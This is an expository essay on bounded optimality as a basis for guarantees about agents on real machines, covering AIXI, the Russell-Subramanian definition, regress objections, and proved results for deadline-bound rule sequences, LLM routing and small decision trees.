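# Bounded optimality as a basis for guarantees about agents on real machines

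## Why do guarantees about ideal agents not carry over to real machines?

Bounded optimality is a standard that an artificial agent meets by running the best program its hardware can execute for the tasks it faces. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s in response to an older theory of perfectly rational agents, which left open how any computer could be one. The standard is appealing for safety because a machine can't be proved to meet a standard that is beyond its abilities. The older theory also has theorems, some of them very strong, but they are about ideal agents rather than programs that a real machine can run.

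### Agents, programs and guarantees

An agent is anything that receives observations and takes actions, such as a thermostat, a chess computer or a person. Its environment is whatever it acts on. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes an environment by its possible states, a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines how much of the state the agent observes. A utility function assigns a number to each history of states. The designer uses it to score outcomes, and the agent need not represent it. A task environment consists of a utility function and either an environment or a probability distribution over environments.

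An *agent function* maps everything an agent has observed so far to its next action. An *agent program* is code that produces an agent function when it runs on a particular machine, and the function it produces depends on how long the code takes to run. If a program needs an hour to pick a move, its agent function outputs "do nothing" for that hour, and by then the situation the move was chosen for may no longer exist. Every program on a given machine produces some agent function, but many agent functions cannot be produced by any program on it. The functions that some program can produce make up the machine's *feasible set*. This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because a function is computable if a program eventually returns its output, but feasible only if the output arrives on time.

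A guarantee here is a theorem of the form "under these assumptions, this system does that". It applies to a physical device only if the assumptions hold where the device operates and the device runs the system described in the theorem.

Guarantees also differ in strength. An average-case guarantee concerns expected performance, weighted by how likely each situation is, while a worst-case guarantee covers every permitted situation, however rare. A brake controller that responds within ten milliseconds on average may still take a second on some inputs, and only a worst-case guarantee would rule that out.

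An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, which computer scientists use as a rough test of whether an algorithm is practical. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so many instances of an NP-hard problem may be easy. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on machine intelligence beyond the human level, point out that approximate solutions often perform well while using far less computation than the worst-case bounds.

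### Three older standards of rationality

*Perfect rationality* is the classical notion from economics and philosophy. A perfectly rational agent need not know everything, but at every instant it acts to maximise its expected utility given what it has observed. Formally, its agent function scores at least as high as every other agent function in the task environment. This definition does not take the machine into account. Russell and Subramanian point out that, outside trivial environments, a computer usually cannot work out the optimal action before the next observation arrives, so the optimal agent function is usually not in the feasible set.

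Much of AI research settled in practice for *calculative rationality*. A calculatively rational system eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate. This can be of little use on a real machine. In chess, for example, a program can in principle use full minimax search, which follows every line of play to the end of the game, assumes best play by both sides, and picks the best move. From a position that is at least a draw, such a program is guaranteed never to lose on the board. But Russell and Subramanian put the time it may need at 10⁵⁰ times too long. Tournament games are timed, and on a traditional chess clock a small flag falls when a player's time runs out. A perfectly rational player would take this observation into account, but the search program ignores it and loses on time while still computing the best move. So the agent function that the program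 produces is not optimal, even though the programmer had the optimal move in mind at each position.

*Metalevel rationality* takes into account the time spent thinking. A metalevel-rational system picks the best combination of computations and final action, where the computations must select the action. In chess with a fixed time per move, it would examine exactly those positions that lead to the best move it could reach within the limit. Such a system would not lose on time, but the definition ignores the computation needed to work out which positions to examine. Choosing the computations is often harder than choosing the move. Rough versions do help in practice. For example, chess programs have long used rules that limit how far ahead they look, but nobody derived those rules from the definition of metalevel rationality or has shown that they are optimal.

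### AIXI, the most general ideal agent

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the clearest case of an impossible machine with a strong theorem about it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the agent acts on each turn, and the environment then returns an observation that includes a numerical reward. AIXI starts with no information about which environment it is in, so it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. The weight of each hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the program describing it, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. On each turn, it takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards up to some horizon, which it calculates by searching all possible sequences of actions and observations and averaging over the weighted hypotheses.

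Genewein and colleagues state that this is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with those weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The guarantee therefore covers average performance over a mathematical population of environments, not over the situations a device will meet.

No computer can run AIXI. Weighing the hypotheses requires knowing which programs reproduce the observations so far, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Hutter's 2003 account still allowed that some procedure would eventually converge on AIXI's choice, though extremely slowly and with no sign that it had done so. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as originally defined, is not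 even computable in the limit. Part of the reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and it can be impossible to establish that they tie, even though picking either would do no harm. A procedure that converges does exist if one changes the definition of value slightly and accepts an agent whose expected reward falls short of the maximum by some small margin. A user could stop this procedure at any moment and read off an answer, but would never learn how good the answer is.

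An obvious remedy is to admit only hypotheses that are short and quick to run, with at most *l* bits and at most *t* steps each. Hutter calculates that the agent is then computable, but its time per action is of the order of 2ˡ · *t*, multiplied by the number of possible futures up to the horizon. The limits cap the work on each hypothesis, but the numbers of hypotheses and futures remain huge. For programs of 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters of text, the factor 2ˡ exceeds 10³⁰⁰. Ten possible actions, ten possible observations and a horizon of twenty turns contribute another factor of 10⁴⁰. The resulting guarantee is also weak. In chess, Hutter notes, the agent is sure to beat only brute-force minimax players with time *t*, which play very badly. A variant called the speed prior, which favours hypotheses that run fast, also restores computability, but Genewein and colleagues still class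 it as impractical.

Hutter's own repair, AIXI*tl*, drops the explicit averaging and searches over agent programs. It first goes through all proofs up to a given length and keeps each program that is proved never to overstate its expected reward. Then, at every turn, it runs all the retained programs that fit the limits *t* and *l* and follows the one with the highest estimate. Measured by claimed reward, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within those limits that has a short enough proof. However, its time per turn is again of the order of 2ˡ · *t*, after a set-up phase that typically takes even longer. The guarantee therefore compares AIXI*tl* only with programs limited to time *t* per turn. It leaves open whether AIXI*tl* is a good use of a machine that could run many other programs in the same time. Hutter says the ideal result would be an agent that takes time *t* and matches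 every other agent limited to time *t*, but he doubts that one exists.

The theory of AIXI deliberately leaves out computing time. Hutter regards separating learning efficiency from computing time as one of its key insights, and gives the example of an encrypted message. AIXI can easily learn to decrypt the message from the public key, because the rule is short: factor the key, then apply the standard formula. But factoring the key could take longer than any practical machine has. This delay has no effect in the theory's turn-taking set-up, because the environment waits for each action however long the agent computes.

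AIXI's assumptions also fail when an AIXI agent shares its world with a second one. AIXI is not computable, so it lies outside the class of environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that each agent has no correct hypothesis about their shared world, so the optimality theorem no longer applies.

### Are ideal standards still useful as approximations?

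The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a defence of ideal agents that resembles the way physicists start with frictionless planes and add friction later. On this view, we first settle the standard for an unlimited reasoner, then ask real ones to come as close as they can. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. The comparison is fair, and it shows that upper limits carry over to real machines. A machine's feasible set is part of the set of all agent functions, so if no agent can score above some value, no program on any machine can either. But a safety guarantee is normally a lower limit on how well the system will do, and a lower limit proved for the ideal agent need not hold for a program that merely resembles it.

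Limits on computing can even reverse a result about ideal agents. Russell and Subramanian cite a result by the game theorist Abraham Neyman on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. If players with unlimited powers of reasoning repeat the game a known number of times, their only equilibrium is to defect. If the players are instead simple automata whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

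Some philosophers object to the ideal on principle, on the ground that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Christopher Cherniak's example is the demand that a person's beliefs be consistent. For 140 logically independent beliefs the number of cases to check has 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes these cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

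### From Simon to Horvitz

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued for replacing the "global rationality of economic man", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means searching until some option is good enough. A satisficer looking for a flat sets a threshold for rent, size and distance from work, and takes the first flat that meets it. This avoids listing every flat and estimating the chance of getting each. But a threshold set too low can lead the satisficer to accept a poor flat, and finding the right level may take as much calculation as optimising would have. Russell and Subramanian add that the best threshold could be computed for certain problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed.

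In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after subtracting the costs of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian interpret type II as metalevel rationality, which optimises the deliberation behind one decision at a time, though they grant that Good may have meant something broader. Good also proposed a nearly practical rule for controlling search in chess, but it was far from optimal by this measure. Such a rule is hard to justify within a single decision, because some other sequence of computations would always have been better. The justification has to come from how the rule performs over many games.

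Eric Horvitz made a similar point about medical systems. Diagnostic systems of the 1980s often used belief networks, graphs that record which probabilities depend directly on which, and exact inference in many such networks is NP-hard. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, asked what a system should do when it cannot finish the calculation. The paper imagines an automated controller for an intensive-care patient with breathing trouble, which needs the probability of some condition before it commits to a costly treatment. One method, random sampling, keeps refining the estimate over time, while another uses a simplified network and gains precision sooner but improves less in the long run. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that shrinks while the patient waits. At first, sampling reaches the higher peak value.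 When the patient suddenly shows signs of poor oxygenation, delay does more harm, so the factor shrinks faster and the cruder method reaches the higher peak. The paper's value curves are illustrative and not based on measurements, but the reversal does not depend on their exact shape.

In one paper, Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for selecting the strategy with the highest expected value from those available to a system, taking into account the time and other resources spent on computing. Making that selection also takes time, which creates a regress that Horvitz proposed to stop with fixed limits. Horvitz's web page *Bounded optimality* traces the idea to that paper and broadens it to mean that the designer optimises expected utility over the whole sequence of problems a system will meet, perhaps over its lifetime, within the constraints of its hardware.

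Russell and Subramanian optimised the program itself. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine has higher expected utility. They chose to optimise programs because programs generate both the actions and the computations, and because programs are what designers control.

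## What does it mean for a program to be bounded-optimal?

Russell and Subramanian's 1995 formal definition of bounded optimality compares all the programs that one machine can run. Each program's score depends on what happens in the world while it runs.

### The definition

The machine, M, runs in discrete time steps. At each step, M takes the program, the contents of its memory and the latest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and produces new memory contents and an action. While the program is still deliberating, M either outputs no action or repeats the previous one, depending on the program's design.

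L_M stands for the set of all programs that M can run. Agent(l, M) stands for the agent function that a program l in this set produces on M, delays included. In principle one could tabulate it by running l on M with every possible sequence of observations and noting the actions. In this notation, the feasible set is:

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M}

Next comes the score. Russell and Subramanian assume for simplicity that environments are deterministic, so an agent function acting in an environment E leads to exactly one history of states. V(l, M, E) is the utility U of the history that results when program l runs on machine M in environment E. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face gives each candidate a probability p(E) and takes the average:

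V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), summed over all E in the set **E**

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program l_opt whose average is the highest in L_M:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M

The formula for perfect rationality is almost the same, but there the maximum is over all agent functions, including those that M cannot produce.

The formula has no penalty term for computation. A slow program loses utility only because the world changes while it runs. Suppose a car's computer can run just two programs for telling obstacles from shadows. The slow one takes eight steps and is right 99% of the time, while the fast one takes two steps and is right 90% of the time. Half of the obstacles are five steps away and half are ten. If a correct answer in time scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the slow program averages 0.495 and the fast one 0.90, so the fast program is bounded-optimal.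 If 95% of the obstacles were ten steps away, the slow program would average about 0.94 and would be bounded-optimal instead.

### Why a best program always exists

A computable function can lie outside the feasible set because its output comes too late, as with full minimax search in chess, or because it needs too much memory. For example, a program that plays back everything it has observed in reverse order is easy to write, but on a machine with fixed memory the record eventually outgrows the space, however fast the machine is. The feasible set therefore depends on the machine's processor and memory, whereas the set of computable functions is the same for every general-purpose computer, because computability theory allows any finite amount of time and memory.

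These limits also guarantee that an optimum exists. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalls looking for a definition of intelligence that would necessarily have a solution. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must have the highest expected utility, provided every program has a definite expected utility. This condition holds if utilities have an upper and a lower limit. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a computer with eight megabytes of program memory. That is about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs has some 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result.

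Without limits on the machine, there may be no optimal agent. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t for pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing one step later always increases the reward, so no agent function is the best. But a machine with fixed memory can count only so far, so there is a longest time it can wait and still press, and a program that waits that long is optimal.

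Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call bounded optimality "attainable by its very definition". The best chess program for a pocket calculator may still play badly, because bounded optimality compares a program only with others on the same machine and sets no minimum level of performance. Knowing that a best program exists also doesn't help anyone find it. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot name the best chess program for their example, and the program they prove optimal is for a simplified mail sorter.

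### What the definition leaves open

The designer supplies the utility function and the distribution over environments. A proof of bounded optimality depends on both, so a program can be optimal for a utility function that leaves out something the designer cares about.

Which program is optimal also depends on the machine. On a computer twice as fast, the careful obstacle detector would finish in four steps, in time for every obstacle, and would beat the quick one. A proof that the quick detector is best on the slower computer would not apply to the faster one.

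Several programs may share the highest score. Some ties are trivial, because two differently written programs can produce the same agent function, but others matter for safety. If the designer's distribution contains no snow, two programs that behave identically on dry and wet roads score the same, even if one brakes in snow and the other accelerates. If that score is the highest, both are bounded-optimal, and the definition does not favour the safer one.

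A bounded-optimal program need not reason in any recognisable way. If the designer is certain of the environment, a best program can be a fixed script of actions, provided the script fits in memory. Russell and Subramanian mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department might choose its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". So if a safety case relies on people being able to read a program's reasons, it must add readability as a requirement, and the best program that meets this requirement may score lower than the bounded-optimal one.

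A bounded-optimal program does not have to make the best decision every time. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) compare it to the best prediction rule that a learning system can choose from a limited class. That rule has the lowest average error in the class, but it may get some cases wrong that a rule outside the class would get right.

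Finally, V measures only what happens once the program is running, so the time spent finding or writing the program doesn't affect its score.

### Which problems should the designer assume?

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, supports bounded optimality as the goal of agent design but doubts that the set of expected problems is clear enough to define that goal. In one example, an agent called Mary sees 100 cases in turn, each a list of numbers, and predicts whether each case's label is 0 or 1. She learns the true label after each prediction and earns one point if she was right. An ideal reasoner would start with prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule after every case, but the full calculation usually takes too much computation. Several standard learning methods are feasible, but none is clearly best across all domains. Even if Mary's computing resources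 are fixed exactly, there is no best program for her until someone specifies where the data will come from.

Das answers that the relevant problems are those the agent would meet if deployed in the real world, so designers should test algorithms on problems that are as realistic as possible. They should also consider all the agent's tasks together. A program that trades shares, manages bank accounts and pays the mortgage has to divide one computer among these jobs, so the best program overall may trade worse than a dedicated trading program on the same machine. Since optimality will usually be impossible to prove, Das would settle for the best known algorithm, meaning the one we would choose if we had to give it control of our own behaviour in that domain.

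This is sensible engineering advice, but it replaces the theorem with a test. A proof needs a list of real-world problems with their probabilities, and nobody has one. Borrowing AIXI's prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, would still leave the designer with a choice. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) spells out, AIXI's weights refer to a fixed reference computer. A different reference computer gives different weights, so the designer would have to choose one, and that choice is harder to connect with anything the agent will meet than a choice of problems and probabilities.

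A program chosen for the wrong distribution over environments can still be close to optimal. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the assumed and real distributions differ by at most δ in the probability they give to any set of environments. Each program's expected utility then differs by at most δ between the two, so the program that is best for the assumed distribution comes within 2δ of the best for the real one. With δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02. This bound is useful in a stable setting with plenty of data, such as a factory line. For an agent acting in the wider world, nobody knows δ, and even a loss of 0.02 could consist entirely of rare disasters.

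### Does optimising under limits lead to a regress?

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, argue that an agent that subtracts the cost of thinking from utility still faces a problem that requires perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent picks the policy π with the highest utility U(π). If that is too hard, a metalevel-rational agent picks the policy with the highest U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. But if we define U′(π) = U(π) − C(π), this agent maximises U′ exactly as a perfectly rational agent would. Finding that maximum also takes computation, so the agent ought to subtract a further cost C′(π), and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can take full account of its own limits by reasoning about them, although such reasoning may still be useful in practice.

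Their alternative measures the cost of a decision in information. Before deliberating, the agent would choose option x with probability Q(x). Deliberation changes this to P(x), and the best P is the one that maximises

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second grows as P moves away from Q, so it penalizes the agent for departing from its initial tendencies. The number α sets the weight of utility relative to this penalty. When α is near zero, the agent stays close to Q, and as α increases, it approaches perfect rationality. The solution gives each option x a probability proportional to Q(x) · exp(αU(x)).

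The agent can produce exactly these probabilities by drawing an option at random from Q and accepting it with probability exp(α(U(x) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility attainable. If it rejects the option, it draws again. It never has to work out how long to search, so the regress does not start. Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. For those utilities and a uniform Q, setting α to 20 takes about 39 draws on average and gives an expected utility of about 0.95. Doubling α to 40 raises these to about 79 draws and 0.97. The figures would hardly change with a billion options if the proportion of good ones stayed the same.

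The parameter α represents all of the agent's limits at once, which is a drawback for guarantees about real machines. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to running time and memory. An engineer therefore cannot tell from their optimum whether a controller will respond within ten milliseconds, whereas the definition of bounded optimality includes the machine's speed.

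Whether the objection also applies to bounded optimality depends on who has to do the optimising. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) divides formal approaches to bounded rationality into "cost-theoretic" ones, which add a cost term to the objective, and "panoramic" ones, which look for the best solution within a restricted class. The argument about U′ is an objection to the cost-theoretic approach. Bounded optimality is panoramic, since it leaves U unchanged and restricts the candidates to L_M. Ortega and colleagues themselves list it separately from metalevel rationality, but they also report a broader objection that any constrained optimisation leads to a regress, and that a bounded agent would have to solve a harder problem than an unbounded one.

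The charge is partly right formally, because the restriction to L_M can be rewritten as a penalty that is zero for feasible agent functions and infinite for all others. Bounded optimality then looks like perfect rationality with an altered utility function. But the regress arises only if the agent must solve this problem itself at run time. Here the designer solves it beforehand, and the agent runs the result. If the best program spends time choosing its computations, M executes those steps too, and any delay they cause lowers V like any other delay. Russell and Subramanian note that the two standards coincide only if the designer is preparing the agent for a single decision in a single situation.

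So the regress objection defeats metalevel rationality as a definition, but not bounded optimality. The designer still faces the objection, because they have to search an enormous set of programs with limited time, and trying to optimise the time spent on design would lead to the same regress. Das also points out that bounded optimality moves the burden of rationality from the agent to the designer without removing it.

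### Human minds as bounded-optimal programs

Cognitive scientists have applied the same definition to people, under names such as computational rationality and resource-rational analysis. Lieder and Griffiths replace L_M with the set of minds that a human brain could support, and look for the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime. For single decisions they subtract a penalty for time and mental effort from expected utility, but they avoid the regress by supposing that evolution and learning have largely solved the problem, so that people rarely have to. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, uses this approach to explain why swimmers worry too much about sharks. Someone who judges a swim by imagining a few outcomes at their true frequencies will usually miss the rare fatal one. Imagining outcomes in proportion to their probability times the size of their utility exaggerates the danger,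 but gives a steadier estimate from a few samples. Such explanations are hard to refute, since a researcher whose model fails can revise the assumed limits of the brain and try again. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a method for building models and say it is too early to know how close people come to the optimum. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026), in *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, develop it at book length. Psychologists have to infer the brain's limits from behaviour and biology, whereas an engineer can look up a machine's memory and clock speed.

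## Which programs have been proved bounded-optimal?

To prove that a program is bounded-optimal, a designer must describe the environment and the utility function, specify which programs the machine can run, give a method for building the program, and show that no other program in that set does better. Russell and Subramanian did all of this for a machine that runs ready-made decision rules one after another. Later authors have proved similar results for choosing among language models, for small decision trees and for memorised chess moves.

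### Decision rules and known time limits

In Russell and Subramanian's setting, tasks come in separate episodes. Each episode ends when the agent acts, and the next one starts from a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Total utility is the sum over episodes, so a program that does better per episode on average also does better overall. In letter sorting, for example, an episode starts when a letter arrives and ends when the machine sends it to a bin, and the choice of bin has no effect on the next letter's address.

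The agent has n decision rules, each of which uses the first observation of the episode to recommend an action. In the proofs, each rule is a black box with a run time t and a quality q, the expected reward from following its recommendation. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order until time runs out or the sequence ends, then follows the highest-quality rule that has finished. If no rule has finished, the program scores zero.

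With a known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. Adding other rules can't help, because the machine follows only one recommendation. If each second instead reduces the result's value by a fixed amount c, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is the single rule with the highest q − ct, where q is the rule's quality and t is its run time. For example, three rules might have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a six-second deadline, the second rule is best. With no deadline and c = 0.05, the rules are worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the third is best.

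### Random deadlines

The problem is harder when the deadline is random. Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer knows the deadline's probability distribution and that the agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives and can act at once. They leave out the case without a signal, where an agent that keeps computing may miss the deadline.

Let T_i be the time at which the i-th rule in a sequence finishes, and P(t) the probability that the deadline has arrived by time t. If the m rules in the sequence are in order of increasing quality, its value is:

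V = Σ q_i · [P(T_{i+1}) − P(T_i)], summed over i = 1 to m, with P(T_{m+1}) set to 1

Each term is a rule's quality times the probability that the deadline falls after that rule finishes and before the next one does.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine runs all three rules in order, they finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the third never finishes in time. The sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second rule alone finishes at 5 seconds and is worth 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. No other sequence of these rules scores higher, so both programs are bounded-optimal. But the quality of their answers depends on when the deadline falls:

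| Deadline falls between | Second rule alone | All three rules in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 s | no answer | no answer |
| 2 and 5 s | no answer | 0.2 |
| 5 and 7 s | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 7 and 10 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second rule alone has no answer in half of all episodes, while the full sequence has no answer in a fifth. The two programs tie because the sequence gains as much between 2 and 5 seconds as it loses between 5 and 7. If having no answer scored −0.1 instead of zero, the sequence would be worth 0.23 and the second rule alone 0.20. So a designer who thinks that having no answer is dangerous has to include a penalty for it in the utility function.

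Finding the best sequence by listing them all soon becomes impractical. Some best sequence always runs its rules in order of increasing quality, because a worse rule after a better one only uses up time. But even with this restriction there are 2ⁿ sequences, or about a trillion for 40 rules. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by extending the best shorter sequences. Number the rules in order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i at time t. Then:

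S(i, t) = max over k < i of [S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) · (1 − P(t))]

The second part is the gain from adding rule i, which raises the quality from q_k to q_i whenever the deadline falls after t. In the example, the first rule contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the second adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the third adds nothing, so the total is again 0.25.

This method's computing time grows no faster than n²L, where L is the total run time of all the rules, counted in time steps. Measuring run times in milliseconds instead of seconds therefore makes L a thousand times larger. Rounding the run times gives a quicker method that comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

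Some distributions allow faster exact methods. If the deadline is equally likely at any time over an interval longer than L, O(n²) time is enough. The same holds for an exponential distribution, where the chance that the deadline falls in the next second doesn't depend on how long the agent has waited. A uniform distribution over a shorter interval, as in the example, takes O(n³). Russell and Subramanian leave open how hard the general problem is, but they cite a proof by John Binder that any method that can only look up P(t) for one value of t at a time needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case.

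### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated letter-sorting machine, based on a real system that used a single neural network on a chip to read addresses. The deadline for each letter is the arrival of the next. The machine scores 1 for sending a letter to the right bin and 0 for the wrong bin. It can also reject a letter immediately, which is better than missorting it. The simulation had 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. It assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of addresses correctly, which is 59% for the one-second network and 99% for the five-second one.

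The comparison covered four designs: the optimal sequence of networks, the best single network, and two single networks that finish in time for 50% and 90% of letters. All four could reject a letter as a fallback. Utility per second peaked at about six letters a minute for both the optimal sequence and the best single network. At that rate, the sequence achieved about 7% more utility than the single network on the same hardware. When letters came slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them, since running a short network first provides an answer if the next letter comes early.

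The simpler designs worked well only at some letter arrival rates. The 50% design matched the best single network when letters arrived an average of two seconds apart or less, but did far worse when the average gap was over five seconds. The 90% design did poorly at average gaps of up to three seconds and caught up when they were over four.

In another test, the average gap between letters stayed at 20 seconds while the variance changed. More variance hardly affected the optimal sequence but increased its advantage over the best single network. This is a good argument for giving real-time systems quick fallback answers. The 7% figure is less informative because it depends on an assumed accuracy curve that real networks may not follow.

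### Learning the rules

The results so far assume that the designer knows the quality of every rule exactly. Russell and Subramanian also prove a theorem for the case where a learning algorithm uses training episodes to find one rule for each possible run time, and the quality of each rule is only estimated. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same run time, and each quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth, then a program that is optimal according to the estimates has an expected utility at most ε + 2ε_q below the bounded optimum.

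The proof constructs a substituted program by replacing each rule in the bounded-optimal program with the learned rule of the same run time. This loses at most ε, because a program's value is a weighted average of its rules' qualities. The designer doesn't know which program is the substituted one and picks the program with the highest estimated value. The estimate may be too low by up to ε_q for the substituted program and too high by up to ε_q for the chosen one, so this choice loses at most another 2ε_q. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the total loss is at most 0.04.

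An unlucky sample of training episodes can break these assumptions, so the bound holds only with high probability. If each rule misses its target with probability at most δ, and each estimate with probability at most δ_q, Russell and Subramanian state that the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the optimal program. This seems slightly too high, because the chosen program may use any of the n learned rules, so all n estimates need to be accurate. A safer figure is 1 − n(δ + δ_q), which is still above 99% for 40 rules when both probabilities are 0.0001.

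The theorem assumes a stationary environment, meaning that training episodes and later episodes come from the same distribution. If the post office starts to handle foreign mail, the estimates may be wrong and the bound no longer applies. Russell and Subramanian call this assumption too restrictive, partly because what an agent learns can affect the situations it meets later. The theorem assumes nothing about what the correct decisions look like, though suitable learning algorithms exist only for some kinds of rules. The designer still has to know the run times and the deadline distribution, although a universal program on a faster machine doesn't need the deadline distribution.

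### Choosing among language models

Choosing between language models involves a similar trade-off, since large models are more often right but cost more to run. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) prove that the best way to assign each query to one of k models, while keeping the average cost within a budget, is to pick the model with the highest q − λc. Here q is the model's estimated quality on that query, c is its estimated cost, and λ depends on the budget. If models tie, the strategy may choose at random between the cheapest and the most expensive of them to use up the budget exactly. The formula is the same as for rules with a fixed time cost, but the estimates here depend on the query, so a maths question and a programming question can go to different models, whereas the mail sorter runs the same sequence for every letter.

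They also prove a result for systems that run one model and then use its answer to decide whether to run another, and which one. With k models there are up to 2^k combinations to compare, and the experiments used between three and eleven models. The benefit depended heavily on how well the system could judge an answer. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software problems, it could check answers against the correct tests. With ten models, the new method scored 54 on a scale that combines quality and cost, compared with 39 for an older method with fixed thresholds. On classification and reasoning tasks without a reliable check, the gain was at most 1.2 points.

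The strategy is therefore optimal only relative to the estimates it uses. The theorem also does not account for the time spent choosing a model, which Dekoninck and colleagues say must stay negligible.

Some other results on sequences of models assume knowledge that real systems usually lack. *Efficient Contextual LLM Cascades through Budget-Constrained Policy Learning* (2024) assumes that an infallible checker flags every wrong answer. Trying models in order of accuracy divided by cost, highest first, then minimises the expected cost. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and costs 1, while another is right 90% of the time and costs 3. Starting with the cheap model costs 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 on average, while starting with the expensive one costs 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1. With more than two models, the argument also requires that one model's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail,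 which is doubtful for hard questions.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the best rule for passing an input from one classifier to a second. The first should pass it on if the second's probability of being right exceeds its own by more than the penalty for passing it on. A real system can only estimate these probabilities.

### Small decision trees

The results so far treat each task separately. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, so a choice made now affects later ones. A policy that lists an action for every state can have millions of entries. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, instead look for the best decision tree up to a given depth. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the state, where each path through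 the questions ends in an action. Its depth is the largest number of questions on any path. If a controller can run only such trees and has time for two questions before each move, the best tree up to depth two is bounded-optimal for it.

In one example, a robot in a maze slips into a neighbouring cell 10% of the time. The best policy of any size reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two takes 13.3 steps.

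For each group of trees, the algorithm computes the best policy that can use, in every state, any action that some tree in the group would take there. Often no single tree produces this policy, but its value is an upper limit for the whole group. If the limit is no higher than the value of the best tree found so far, the algorithm discards the group. Otherwise it checks whether a tree in the group produces the policy, and if none does, it splits the group and repeats the process on each part. The number of trees is finite, so the search eventually ends with a best tree, but in tests with up to 10,000 states and depths of up to eight, most runs reached the 20-minute limit first. The tree returned by such a run may be the best, but there is no proof that it is.

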